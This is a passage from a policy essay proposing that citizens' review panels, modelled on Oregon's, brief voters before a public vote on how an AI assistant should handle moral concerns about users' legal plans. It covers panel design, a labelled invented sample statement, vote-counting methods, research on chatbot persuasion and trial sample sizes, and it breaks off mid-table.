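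Real voters rarely meet these assumptions, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. A Citizens' Statement would help with one of them, because readers learn some facts that might make them better judges of a norm. It would hurt the other, because they all get the same page and a mistake on it could push many votes in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument for democracy that starts from doubt about this. The theorem could also apply to experts voting among themselves.

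Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone. In one arrangement they mention, the public identifies the reasons that matter and experts add important ones that people have missed. Oregon's reviews already work a little like this, and they lead up to a vote that decides the question, which the companies' exercises lack. Measured against the four conditions, the cases compare as follows:

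| | Defined question | Known electorate | Date | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's joint chatbot measure (2026) | Yes, once the final text was official | Yes, California voters | Yes, but it never qualified | Yes, it would have become law |
| Local data center votes (2026) | Yes, but on land use | Yes, local voters | Yes | Yes |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | No, participants proposed the rules | No, only a sample took part | No public vote | No, Anthropic decided |
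| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise (2025) | No, people compared answers | No, only a sample took part | No public vote | No, OpenAI decided |
| Meta's community forums (2023 and 2024) | Partly, a set of survey questions | No, only a sample took part | No public vote | No, Meta decided |
| Facebook's votes (2009 and 2012) | Yes, but on site rules | Yes, active users | Yes | Only if 30% of users voted |

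## What would a review layer for AI norms look like, step by step?

Nobody appears to have proposed a CIR-style panel for a public vote on an AI norm. The closest proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would have 100 randomly selected Americans study AI for three months and then choose three model constitutions. Developers would have to train their models on one of them to win federal contracts. These citizens would make the decision themselves, so there would be no voters to brief. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop AI, not on how models should behave. The design below therefore follows Oregon's procedure except where a vote on an AI norm seems to require a change.

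Take the question of whether an AI assistant should raise moral concerns about a user's lawful plan when the user hasn't asked for its opinion. A landlord, for example, might want a letter ending a 79-year-old tenant's lease with the shortest notice the law allows. Suppose the developer of a widely used assistant agrees to an online vote on this question in one country, and promises beforehand to apply the result there for two years. Voters choose between three rules for plans that are legal but likely to do serious harm to somebody who hasn't agreed to them:

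- "Only if asked": the assistant helps, and discusses the morality of the plan only if the user brings it up.
- "Mention once": the assistant helps, and mentions its concern once, in no more than two sentences.
- "Raise it first": the assistant explains its concern, and helps only after the user confirms the request.

Under "only if asked", the landlord gets only the letter. Under "mention once", the assistant adds below the letter that an older tenant may need more time to find a home. Under "raise it first", the assistant makes this point and waits for the landlord's reply before writing the letter.

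| Step | In Oregon | For an AI norm | What organizers have to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Petitioners write a measure and the commission selects it | An independent commission writes the options | Who may suggest questions |
| Electorate | Registered voters | All adults in a country, or account holders | Whether people who don't use the assistant may vote |
| Panel | 18 to 24 voters, matched to the electorate | The same, also matched by use of AI | Which traits matter most |
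| Evidence | Advocates, witnesses and documents | The same, plus real answers under each option | Who writes the test requests |
| Feedback | Advocates comment on their own side's argument and the findings | Advocates for every option and the developer comment | Whether advocates may correct the other side |
| Statement | Up to 250 words a part, often with vote counts | The same, with sample answers | Whether to print the panel's vote |
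| Delivery | Voters' pamphlet | The screen on which people vote | Whether the text is already open or behind a link |

### Who asks and who votes

A developer that wrote its own ballot could get the result it wanted by how it worded the options. An option called "lecture the user" would lose and one called "show basic decency" would probably win, even if both described the same behavior. An independent commission should therefore choose the question and write the options, although users, outside groups and the developer could make suggestions.

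The commission must also make sure the developer can carry out every option. In their 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project removed the suggestion "The AI should report illegal activity". As *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains, a new principle doesn't give a model a way to report a crime. Dropping an unworkable suggestion does little harm in a consultation, but dropping the winner of a vote would break a promise. Before the panel meets, the developer should confirm in writing that it can and will train its assistant on each option, and after that nobody should be able to change the text.

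A vote among account holders would be easy to organize because the developer already has a list of them. But it would leave out the tenant, who may never have used the assistant. Users benefit from an assistant that does what they want without comment, but some of the resulting harm falls on other people. All adults in the country are therefore the better electorate for a norm about harm to others, though account holders are probably enough for a norm that affects only the user, such as how formal the assistant should be.

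### What the panel sees

The commission would send invitations to a random sample of the electorate and pick 24 people from those who accept. It should match the panel to the electorate on Oregon's criteria and on how often people use AI, because enthusiasts are more likely to give up four days to discuss it. Employees of AI developers shouldn't be eligible.

*Can Voters Trust Each Other?* (Gastil, 2022) puts the cost of an Oregon panel at about $75,000, which donors there have struggled to provide. A large AI developer could easily afford it, but it shouldn't be able to withhold the money when it dislikes a question. It could pay for several reviews before the commission has chosen any questions, with no right to a refund.

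A panel reviewing an AI norm can see some of its effects directly, whereas the Measure 73 panel had to rely on witnesses to learn what the proposed law would do. The developer would prepare three versions of the same model, one for each option. Independent testers would write 60 requests for every version to answer, half for plans likely to do serious harm to someone else and half for harmless plans. If the panel split into four groups of six, each group could take 15 requests and read 45 answers. Panelists should also be able to enter their own requests, so that they don't depend entirely on the testers' choices.

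They need to see real answers because a model doesn't always follow its written rules. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, admitted at a Harvard event in September 2026 that Claude doesn't yet follow its constitution "100 percent of the time". Real answers may also change people's opinions of a rule, since someone who likes the idea of one polite remark may like it less after seeing it attached to a plan to cancel a gym membership.

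The answers don't show what users do next. To find that out, the developer would have to give each version to some users and let outside researchers record how many change their plans or stop using the assistant. The panel would also hear from advocates for each option and from neutral witnesses, such as a housing adviser who knows what happens to tenants after short notice.

### From the draft to the ballot

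Once the panel has a draft, advocates for all three options should be able to point out factual errors anywhere on the page. Engineers from the developer should check the technical claims. The panel would have the final say, and the commission would publish every comment with the panel's reply, so that the developer couldn't privately persuade the panel to drop an embarrassing finding.

The statement should show how the assistant answers the same request under each option, because most voters will grasp an example faster than a rule. It should also say which model version the panel tested. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes, a panel's text can be due as early as 70 days before the election. An online vote needs no printing, so the panel could finish a week before voting opens and work with a more recent model.

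On voting day, the full statement would appear directly above the three options. Voters could miss it if it were behind a link, since about half of Oregon's voters never noticed a page that the state had mailed to their homes. Voters who don't want to read it could scroll past. Anyone without internet access would get the statement and the ballot together by mail.

### A mock statement

The statement below is invented. No panel has met, nobody has run these tests, and all the numbers are made up.

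> **INVENTED EXAMPLE**
>
> **Citizens' Statement: Should the assistant raise moral concerns about legal plans?**
>
> We are 24 randomly selected adults who studied this question for four days. These are our opinions and not the developer's.
>
> **Key findings** (with the number of panelists who agreed)
>
> 1. The three options apply only to legal plans. The assistant has other rules for illegal ones. (24)
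> 2. In tests, the "mention once" version commented on 22 of 30 harmful plans and 5 of 30 harmless ones. (24)
> 3. The "raise it first" version commented on 26 of 30 harmful plans and held up 9 of 30 harmless ones. (24)
> 4. In a trial, 6 percent of users who received a comment changed their plan. We don't know if this helped anybody. (21)
> 5. None of the options defines "serious harm", so the developer would decide many cases. (19)
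>
> **Reasons to raise concerns** (15 panelists)
>
> - The people who may get hurt aren't in the conversation. A short comment reminds the user that they exist.
> - A decent friend would say something. The user is still free to go ahead.
>
> **Reasons to stay silent unless asked** (9 panelists)
>
> - Adults can make legal decisions without a company's software judging them. The assistant knows only one side of the story.
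> - People who feel judged may stop asking for help, including help that would have led to a kinder plan.
>
> **Our final vote** was 12 for "mention once", 9 for "only if asked" and 3 for "raise it first". Another panel could have voted differently.

Like the Portland panel of 2018, this invented panel kept its facts separate from its value judgments. Findings 2 and 3 report mistakes because voters might otherwise assume that the assistant would recognize every harmful plan.

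The developer would probably want to remove Finding 5 more than any other. The finding also reveals a flaw in the ballot that the panel can report but not fix, because the text is already final.

Oregon's format of two opposing arguments fits less well with three options. The three supporters of "raise it first" share a section with twelve people who don't want the assistant to delay anyone. If a ballot had four or five options, the panel should write a short argument for each.

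### From votes to a written rule

The result of a vote with three options can depend on how organizers count it. Suppose 100 people vote, with these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only if asked | Mention once | Raise it first |
| 25 | Mention once | Only if asked | Raise it first |
| 35 | Raise it first | Mention once | Only if asked |

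If people can vote only for their favorite, "only if asked" wins with 40 votes and "mention once" comes last. Yet "mention once" would win a two-way vote against either of the other options, since 60 of the 100 people prefer it to "only if asked" and 65 prefer it to "raise it first".

Asking voters to rank the options reveals this, but the winner still depends on how the rankings are counted. A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Mention once" wins with 125 points, ahead of "only if asked" with 105 and "raise it first" with 70. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. It would eliminate "mention once" first, and "only if asked" would then win by 65 to 35.

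Comparing the options in pairs seems best here. The three rules range from the quietest assistant to the most outspoken, and most people will presumably like a rule less the further it is from their favorite. In that case, with an odd number of voters, the favorite of the voter in the middle beats every other option. On questions without such a scale, the results can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The commission should announce before the vote how it would choose a winner if that happened.

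Voters could instead give weights to a set of principles, for example by dividing 100 points between respecting the user's choices, protecting other people and being candid. But if the average weights were 45, 35 and 20, an engineer couldn't work out from them what the assistant should do about the landlord's letter. Weights also reward exaggeration, because a voter who thinks the user's choices deserve 60 points can pull the average further toward her view by giving them 100. Weights may be useful for setting broad priorities, but for a single norm a choice between complete rules is much clearer.

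The commission also has to decide how much support a rule needs. In Anthropic's experiment, 58 percent of participants wanted the AI to actively address historical injustices and systemic biases, and 27 percent were against it. Democracy Technologies reports that the statement didn't make it into the public constitution because there was no consensus, although it would have passed easily in a majority vote. A high threshold protects minorities from rules they strongly oppose. But if no option reaches it, the developer keeps its current rule, so a high threshold benefits a developer that likes that rule.

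If "mention once" wins, the developer would copy the exact ballot wording into its constitution or model specification. It would also state which rules take priority over it, such as those on illegal plans, and give examples. The 60 test requests are a good source for these, especially if panelists have recorded which plans they considered seriously harmful.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a way to catch changes of meaning at this stage. A language model drafted objectives for AI behavior from the public's contributions, and about seven mental health professionals spent an hour or two improving them. The researchers then asked the public to vote on each edited objective and rank them, in case the model or the professionals had strayed from what people wanted. For the rule on moral concerns, former panelists could check the developer's examples, which would be much cheaper than another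 mass vote.

The examples still won't cover some requests, and the model's behavior on those may depend on the people who rate its answers during training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes choosing these raters by a lottery with demographic quotas, or weighting their ratings to similar effect. Raters chosen this way could judge which harms are serious, so the company's staff would make fewer of those decisions.

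Before release, independent testers would repeat the panel's tests on the finished model and publish the results. If the model comments on only 12 of the 30 harmful plans, down from 22 in the panel's tests, the developer hasn't delivered what people voted for.

### Showing the statement to half the voters

An online vote could also test whether the statement changes how people vote. The software would randomly assign each voter either to see the statement before voting or to vote first, then see the statement and have the chance to change their answer. Only final votes would count, so everyone would have seen the statement before their counted vote.

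The early answers show raw preferences, and the votes of the group that saw the statement first are closer to informed preferences. Suppose 41 percent choose "mention once" before seeing the statement, and 49 percent choose it in the group that saw the statement first. With 5,000 people in each group, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 2 points, much smaller than in any experiment on a Citizens' Statement so far. If only 40 percent of the group shown the statement actually read it, and it had no effect on the rest, the shift among readers was 8/0.4, or 20 points.

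People don't like to reverse a decision they have just made, so some may keep their early answer even if they would have voted differently had they read first. If 46 percent of the group that voted early finally choose "mention once", compared with 49 percent of the other group, the 3-point gap roughly measures this reluctance. This reluctance slightly biases the total toward raw preferences, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

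If both groups favor the same option, neither side can easily claim that it won only because voters were uninformed or because the panel influenced them. If the groups favor different options, people will at least know that the panel's statement affected voters' choices, which nobody could establish for Oregon's very close vote on Measure 92.

However, the comparison doesn't reveal what the public really wants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. The commission should therefore decide before the vote that the final answers count, whichever group they come from.

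Some people in the group that votes first will already have read about the statement in the news, so the measured effect would be too small. A short voting period would help, and organizers could ask people afterwards what coverage they had seen.

### One panel, several panels or a drafting panel

The design so far uses a single panel that describes options written by others. Organizers could also hold panels in several countries or let the panelists write the options:

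| | Approximate cost at Oregon's price | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | $75,000 | Simple and quick | Can't repair a badly written option |
| Panels in five countries | $375,000, plus translation | Can show where facts or values differ between countries | Readers may mistake chance for national differences |
| A drafting panel, then a second panel for the statement | $150,000 or more | Ordinary people shape the choice itself | Takes longer, and the options may be harder to train |

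Panels in several countries make sense for an assistant used worldwide, because whether an uninvited comment seems caring or rude probably depends partly on where people live. Each panel would receive the same test results, translated, and write its own statement. Voters would see their own country's statement and could read the others. A finding that all five panels accept is more credible than one from a single panel, but a vote of 13 to 11 in one country and 11 to 13 in another is not evidence of a national difference.

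Each country could then vote separately and get its own rule. If the developer wanted a single rule for all countries, the votes from one very large country could outnumber the rest.

Surveys can help organizers decide where separate panels are worth the money. The Collective Intelligence Project recently had 1,103 people in 69 countries vote on one another's ideas. That averages 16 people per country, and the organization warns that the results aren't nationally representative. But larger samples in a few countries could show where opinions on a norm diverge.

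A drafting panel would suit questions on which the ready-made options are poor. In the mock statement, panelists complained that nobody had defined "serious harm". A drafting panel could have defined it as, for instance, the loss of a home, a job or someone's health. But people who have written a rule tend to defend it, so a second panel should write the statement. Frazier's council would choose from existing constitutions instead of drafting one, even after three months of preparation. Drafting a single rule is a much smaller task, and a week might be enough.

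A developer that has never honored a public vote should start with one panel in one country, on one question.

None of these variants lets other voters help write the statement, a limitation of the CIR that Gastil wants to overcome. He proposes an online voting guide that the public would write without a panel. An earlier site in Washington State, the Living Voters Guide, gives some idea of what to expect. In 2010, 477 people created accounts, and 31 percent of them added at least one argument for or against a measure. Users could also list the arguments they found important, and 42 percent of the lists included both sides. A site like this would attract mostly people who already care about the question, so it couldn't replace a random panel. But opening one a month before the panel meets would be a cheap way to collect arguments that advocates and witnesses might miss.

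### AI tools for the panel and its readers

AI could make several of these steps cheaper, but the developer whose norm is on the ballot shouldn't supply the tools. Its competitors may also have an interest in the result. The commission would have to choose a model, test it and publish the instructions it gives the model.

Translation is probably the safest use of AI here. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, notes that researchers are much better at evaluating a translation than a summary of a political debate meant to reflect every opinion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favor using AI to summarize and moderate large discussions but warn that summaries often underrepresent minority views. A model could therefore sort thousands of public comments by subject for the panel, as long as panelists can open the originals.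 It shouldn't write the findings, because the vote counts are worthless unless the panelists have argued over the sentences they vote on.

Readers will have questions that one page can't answer, and some will turn to a chatbot even if organizers don't provide one. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. General-purpose chatbots can invent facts or give biased or outdated answers, so it would be better for organizers to offer one that relies on the statement and the panel's evidence.

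*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested something similar around California's November 2024 election. Voters were randomly given either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident, and those who knew little found it easier to get information. The chatbot had no clear effect on which way people voted. That is reassuring for anyone who fears it would steer voters, but it also means that better answers may not change many votes.

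*AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for questions about AI bills, has two features worth copying. It divides each answer into short claims, labels each one as fact, analysis or proposal, and links it to evidence. Its instructions also tell the model not to conclude that a bill lacks a safeguard just because the passages it retrieved don't mention one. In a review layer with these features, a voter who asked whether "mention once" applies to business plans would get the rule's wording and any relevant testimony, with the model's inferences labeled.

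Organizers could test such a chatbot for undue influence with the method in *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares how people's views change after talking with a language model to how they changed after group deliberation on the same questions. The questions include 17 proposals on chatbot behavior that 393 Americans discussed at Meta's 2023 forum. If the chatbot moved people's views in a direction that deliberation hadn't, organizers would have reason to look for bias. If the changes matched, that would be only weak evidence of neutrality, because it wouldn't show how the chatbot handles a new question.

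Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reports that Clay Shentrup, a software engineer in Portland, has already gone further and replaced the panel with AI. He had Claude simulate three citizens' reviews because he couldn't afford real ones, then submitted the results to the Lane County, Oregon, voters' pamphlet, which printed them in May 2026. The 23 simulated jurors voted 16 to 7 to let Eugene's department heads live outside the city and 13 to 10 against a local bill of rights for watersheds. They voted only 12 to 11 to repeal increases in gas taxes and other transportation fees, while polls suggested that voters would overwhelmingly reject the increases.

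Shentrup presents the simulations as a demonstration of the idea. The vote counts look like Oregon's but don't mean the same thing, because one model wrote the views of all 23 jurors and nobody knows whether real people would have reached the same conclusions. Simulating a review of an AI norm raises a further problem, because a model's output would help decide how models should behave. A simulation could still serve as a rehearsal, showing the commission which arguments its witness list doesn't cover.

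After the vote, AI might also help explain the decision to people who lost. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had a voice-based AI interviewer ask people about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. In an experiment with 181 online workers, everyone encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Some could explore a chart of other participants, with recordings and excerpts about the experiences behind their views. These participants considered the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's perspectives, but they weren't consistently more willing to talk to those who disagreed.

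If "mention once" won, a landlord who had voted for silence could listen to a recording of a tenant who'd had a month to leave her home, and a tenant could listen to someone who felt insulted when software questioned his motives. The recordings should come from real people on both sides, since otherwise they would just be more campaigning.

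## Where might the parallel with Oregon fail, and how could it be tested?

Oregon's panels wrote about a measure whose text stayed the same until election day, and the state mailed their page to registered voters. A panel on an AI norm would start without any of these advantages. Organizers could make up for most of them, but several of the remedies need cooperation from a developer that may dislike the likely result.

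### No pamphlet and no register

No official booklet reaches everyone who might vote on an AI norm. The pilots outside Oregon had the same problem, and news coverage and websites were a poor substitute. Showing the statement on the voting screen would solve it, but the developer would normally control that screen. The developer could obey a rule to display the statement and still set it in small gray type that people scroll past. If the commission hosted the ballot on its own website instead, some voters would never click through. It's probably better to keep the ballot in the app and have the commission decide the layout and check what ordinary users see on their phones.

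It's also unclear who the voters would be, because a developer has a list of accounts rather than a register of people like Oregon's. One person may have three accounts, a family may share one, and somebody with the right software could open thousands. Within one country, organizers could check voters against the electoral roll, but some people would skip the vote rather than prove their identity to vote on how a chatbot should behave.

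The world has no electoral roll, and a random worldwide panel of 24 would be far too small. A country with 1 percent of the world's adults would have nobody on it almost four times in five. The practical remedy is to hold votes only in countries with a reliable register and to present each result as that country's choice. People elsewhere would remain without a say, which is a real loss.

### What only the developer knows

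Anyone can look up what Oregon spends on prisons, but the developer may be the only one with records of how often an assistant misjudges a user's plan, or how many people stop using it after an unwelcome comment. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista points out that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so outsiders can hardly tell what biases affect the answers.

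A developer that prefers one option could give the panel figures that are accurate but flattering, such as satisfaction scores without the complaints. Independent tests of the model's answers would catch only some of this. The commission should therefore list the records it needs before the panel meets, and let outside researchers inspect the confidential ones. If the developer refuses to answer a panelist's question, the Citizens' Statement should report the refusal, since most companies would probably answer to avoid that.

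Having an independent commission write the options prevents slanted wording, but a developer can still frame the debate by choosing which questions go to a vote. It might let people decide how politely the assistant comments on their plans but never ask whether their conversations should be stored. Users should be able to force a question onto the ballot by petition, with verified signatures.

### A model that changes before the vote

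A model can change after the panel has studied it, unlike a ballot measure. Infobae's *La IA está cambiando las elecciones y la política* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked about a dozen models about elections almost daily from July 2024. They used some 600 questions, each in 21 variants, and collected more than 16 million answers. The answers to identical questions changed over time, sometimes abruptly. Some changes coincided with updates the developers had announced, and others had no clear explanation.

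If a model changed during a review, the sample answers on the panel's page could be out of date by voting day. The developer should keep the tested versions unchanged until voting closes, except to repair a dangerous fault. Testers should also repeat the panel's requests on the day voting opens, and the commission should print a correction if the results differ by more than a margin set in advance. The 60 requests in the mock review would be too few for this check. If the model commented on 22 of 30 harmful plans in the first test and 19 in the second, the difference could easily be chance, because a model doesn't always answer the same request in the same way. Several hundred requests would give a much clearer result.

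### Too many norms for a page each

If a developer's guidelines contained 200 norms, giving each one its own panel at Oregon's price of about $75,000 would cost $15 million. A voter who spent five minutes on each panel's statement would need almost 17 hours to read them all. Even some enthusiasts would give up, and the remaining voters would represent the public poorly.

Organizers would have to reserve reviews for a few norms that affect many people and divide the public. They could use surveys to identify these and leave the rest to the developer or a standing citizens' council.

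Some norms also seem too technical for a popular vote. Few voters have a view on how much weight a model should give to instructions embedded in a web page, but most could say whether an assistant should ever spend their money because of such instructions. The ballot should ask what the assistant should do and leave the method to engineers. If the commission can't explain the difference between two options with an everyday example, it shouldn't put them to a vote.

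### Chatbots as rival advisers

A voter who wants advice can now ask a chatbot instead of reading a panel's statement. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8 percent of adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of these, 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3 percent of all adults. Oregon's statements reached a much larger share of voters. But people who vote on an AI norm would probably use chatbots more than most people do, and many might consult the assistant whose behavior is on the ballot.

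A chatbot can influence voters without recommending anything. NPR followed a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote and then compared the candidates by his own criteria. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter tried Claude on a California campaign finance measure. Claude said the measure would give candidates more choice in how to fund their campaigns, while the reporter thought it was really about the influence of big money. Both descriptions could be true, but a voter could easily decide differently depending on which one they read.

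Factual errors are also common in chatbot answers. The Brennan Center for Justice found at least one in 32.5 percent of the answers it evaluated, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

Chatbots can shift voters' opinions when developers or campaigns tell them to persuade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favored candidate rose by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least ten points. Voters presumably have firmer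 opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, so the effect on a vote about an unfamiliar AI norm would probably be closer to the effect on the ballot measure.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a larger 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, covered 707 political issues and 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Discussing an issue with a chatbot was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by AI. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

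Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. They weren't told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, it persuaded people to give almost 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

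| Experiment | Method | Average shift, in points out of 100 | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | AI conversation about a presidential candidate | 2–3 | About a third after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | AI conversation about a ballot measure | 10 or more | Not given |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 200-word AI message | 6–7 | Not given |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | AI conversation | 9–10.5 | 36–42% after a month |
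| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation with an elite debater | 8 | Nothing detectable for human persuaders as a whole |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI conversation | 13 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The AI's advantage in 2026 seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited another version to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

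### Could one page compete?

These figures can't be compared directly with the knowledge gains from a Citizens' Statement. The persuasion experiments measured how far people moved toward a position the researchers had assigned, whether or not it was right, while the knowledge tests counted correct answers. A perfectly balanced statement could teach people a lot without changing average opinion, because some readers would move in each direction.

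Persuasion and learning can also happen together. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this was true even when the chatbots were told to be more persuasive. So a voter may leave a one-sided conversation knowing more facts, nearly all of them chosen to support one option.

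A written page might be able to compete with a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, the written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found an even smaller difference. Its AI treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither interaction nor tailoring was demonstrably better than one generic message. The effects of conversation also fade, while a statement on the voting screen reaches people as they vote. In the Measure 73 and Korsholm experiments, a panel's page changed the share of people planning to vote yes or no by 26 and 16 points. Those studies were small, but they suggest a balanced page can move votes considerably.

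On the other hand, readers can't get a reply to their objections from a Citizens' Statement, and its five to nine findings may look thin next to a chatbot's 37 claims. No experiment described here tests a statement against a persuasive chatbot, so any prediction is a guess. The statement will probably do reasonably well against an ordinary chatbot that answers questions, and badly against one instructed to persuade.

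The effect on a vote depends on how many people have such conversations. If a conversation moved each of the 8 percent in Pew's survey 13 points in the same direction, average opinion would move by about one point. If half the voters asked the developer's own assistant, average opinion could move by more than six points. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that developers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A developer would have an obvious motive to do this in a vote on its own assistant's rules.

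Until voting closes, organizers could require the assistant to answer questions about the ballot only from the statement and the panel's evidence. Outside testers could check this by posing as supporters of each option. The rule wouldn't bind other companies' chatbots, so the ballot page might also warn that those could be biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings of bias made people less likely to find a chatbot persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally, so a warning could put people off the organizers' own assistant. Warnings would be best saved for chatbots that testers have caught taking sides.

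### Is the layer necessary?

There is a good case for dropping the panel, the statement and even the mass vote. A developer could instead pay a representative sample of 1,000 people to spend half an hour reading a balanced briefing and choosing a rule. At £12 an hour, roughly what participants earned in the 2026 persuasion study, their pay would total £6,000. Nearly all of them would see the briefing, and the margin of error would be about three points. An Oregon-style panel costs roughly nine times as much, and voters would still have to read its statement.

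A panel could also make the decision itself, as in Frazier's proposed council, which would spend months on the subject instead of minutes. Or organizers could let thousands of people deliberate online with AI help, which Enríquez and colleagues argue would cost little for each extra participant. If that works, there may be less reason to have two dozen people study the issue and inform everyone else.

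The reply is weakest against the survey. A developer that writes the balanced briefing can still frame the question, but a panel could write the briefing for a survey just as well as for a vote, and the developer could promise to follow either result. However, a survey can't give a vote to everyone the rule affects. People who lose may accept a result more readily when they had the chance to vote on it. In the basic income experiment by Germann and colleagues, holding a referendum raised fairness ratings more than adding a citizens' assembly did.

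A panel with the power to decide is harder to recommend. Twenty-four people are too few to settle a close question reliably, and larger assemblies are expensive. Fulay and colleagues note that in-person deliberation can often include only 100 to 200 people and that assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Voters also seem to like advice that leaves the choice to them. In a 2022 survey cited by democracy.community, 77 percent of likely California voters supported an independent citizens' commission to study initiatives and make recommendations to the public, though this doesn't show whether they would have supported a commission that could decide for them.

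For most norms, a good survey is better value for money. A citizens' review makes sense for the few norms where people are likely to reject a decision they didn't get to vote on, and only if the developer has promised to honor the result. Even then, voters have to learn more from the review than from a page the developer could write at almost no cost.

### A trial

Researchers could test the parallel with Oregon before any developer commits to a binding vote. A real panel would study a norm, such as whether an assistant should raise moral concerns about a legal plan, and write a statement on it. The developer would write a summary of the same length. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive the statement, the summary or nothing, and everyone would see the same ballot.

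The BallotBot study by Ash and colleagues is a useful model because it surveyed California voters three times around election day and registered its plans in advance. Here, the first survey could record people's values and initial preferences. The second would follow a week later, right after the reading, and the third four weeks after that. The trial would measure four outcomes:

- **Knowledge:** ten true/false claims, scored from −2 to +2 as in the CIR experiments. People with no stake in the statement or the summary should write them from the ballot text and the test results, so that neither page has a built-in advantage.
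- **Choice:** the option people pick, and whether it fits the values they reported earlier. Stanford's experiment with an AI voter guide found a closer match between people's policy preferences and their chosen candidates, so researchers can measure this.
- **Stability:** whether people pick the same option four weeks later. If readers of the statement drift back to their old choice, the page probably gave them a passing impression rather than a reason.
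- **Acceptance:** how fair people find the result, and how willing they are to live with it, when their option loses.

Acceptance of the result is the hardest outcome to measure. If the statement changes people's votes, it also changes who loses, so the losers in the three groups may be different kinds of people. Researchers should define the losers by their preference in the first survey, before anyone has read anything. The trial also needs a real consequence, because people can easily accept losing a vote that has no effect. The developer could agree to apply the winning rule for a month.

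The same design could also test whether the statement protects readers from persuasion by chatbots. After the reading, half of each group would talk to an AI that argues for a randomly chosen option. If people who had read the statement then changed their views less than the others did, the statement would have given them some protection. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards what the AI had been instructed to do.

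### How many people the trial needs

The required number depends on the effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The difference between two group averages varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. By the usual 5 percent convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all trials would find no significant difference. To be detected in 80 percent of trials (80 percent power), the effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. So d must equal 2.80 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

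For d = 0.18, the average knowledge gain in the pooled CIR experiments, n is 15.68/0.0324, or about 480 people per group. That assumes researchers show the statement to everyone in the treatment group. If they only send it out and 44 percent read it, as in Oregon in 2014, the average effect across that group falls to 0.44 × 0.18, or about 0.08. Because n is proportional to 1/d², the sample has to grow about fivefold, to 2,500 per group.

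Researchers have to compare everyone they sent the statement to with everyone they didn't. They can't count only the people who read it, because those people chose to read it.

Other comparisons need even more people. Gastil and colleagues found that the statement's advantage over an official guide was about 6 percentage points of correct answers, compared with about 10 overall. If the advantage over a developer's summary is smaller in the same proportion, d would be about 0.11. For choice, the table assumes that the statement raises support for an option from 41 to 46 percent among readers, and uses the equivalent formula for percentages:

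| Comparison | People per group if everyone reads | People per group if 44% read |
|---|---|---|
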